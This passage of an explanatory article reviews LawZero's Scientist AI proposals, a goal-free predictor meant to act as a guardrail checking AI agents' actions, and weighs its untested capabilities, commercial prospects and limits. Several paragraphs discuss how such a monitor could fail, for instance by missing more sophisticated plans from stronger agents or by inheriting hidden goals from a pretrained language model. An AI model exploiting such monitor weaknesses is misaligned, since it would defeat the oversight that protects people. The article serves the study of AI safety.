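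In their 2026 safety paper, Bengio and colleagues present it as an advantage that a system built around a predictor without goals can still search databases, use tools or act. The goals would be written in code that people can inspect, and the guardrail would check each action. They leave the design of a capable agent for later work, and LawZero describes agentic extensions as current research. Such an agent would still tend to pick plans whose benefits the predictor has overestimated.

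The estimator's own capabilities are also uncertain. Bengio and colleagues argue that it would keep everything a language model learns about text, because one could recover a language model's predictions by asking the estimator how likely the author is to have written each possible next word. They expect this to work with the same data and computing power, but they haven't tested it.

An estimator that could do this could also predict what a skilled criminal would write. Fornasiere and colleagues therefore propose that a public version accept only factual questions and refuse questions about the behaviour of agents, such as what an expert chemist would do in the user's place to make an illegal drug. Taken literally, the rule against questions about agents would also exclude many questions about elections and markets, so a safe public version might be far less useful for forecasting than the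 underlying system.

The two LawZero papers of 2026 report no experiments with a working Scientist AI. Fornasiere and colleagues write that the work is under way and that LawZero is evaluating each component at increasing scales. The 2025 proposal cites networks that learned to generate causal models in roughly the right proportions. These networks were much smaller than leading AI systems and worked on narrow subjects with short theories. The proposal states that nobody has yet shown how to scale the methods up.

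### Competing with agents

The Scientist AI might come too late to matter, since leading companies are already building general-purpose agents. Bengio and colleagues respond with two plans that can proceed in parallel. In the short term, they propose fine-tuning an existing language model to estimate the harm in an agent's proposed actions, and in the long term, training the full system from scratch.

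The strongest safety argument applies only to the long-term plan, because the 2026 theorem is about a randomly initialised system that learns from labelled data. LawZero could have a guardrail in use fairly soon by building on an existing language model, but such a model has already learned to imitate human writers, so the case that the guardrail has no hidden goals would be much weaker. A guardrail must also be at least as capable as the agent it checks, according to the 2025 proposal. If agents improve faster than the Scientist AI, it may fail to recognise their more sophisticated plans as harmful.

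Customers may also prefer agents because they do the work instead of answering questions about it. LawZero replies that its system can make agents safer, so it doesn't have to replace them. A hospital might pay for a guardrail that stops an AI agent from ordering a dangerous dose, even if the guardrail can't place orders itself. A company that wants an agent to manage its advertising, where mistakes do little harm, may not think the guardrail is worth the cost of the extra computation.

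The 2025 proposal gives one reason why the Scientist AI might catch up. The rules of Go fit on a page, but playing well takes a large neural network. AlphaGo surpassed human players by learning from games generated with those rules as well as from human games. Similarly, a system that had learned compact causal rules about the world could generate its own practice questions and would need less real data than a language model. However, AlphaGo's programmers knew the rules in advance, and Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that this approach has generally been less successful when a system has to learn the rules first. If the system learned a false rule about how a drug works, it would generate practice questions with wrong answers and train itself to give those answers.
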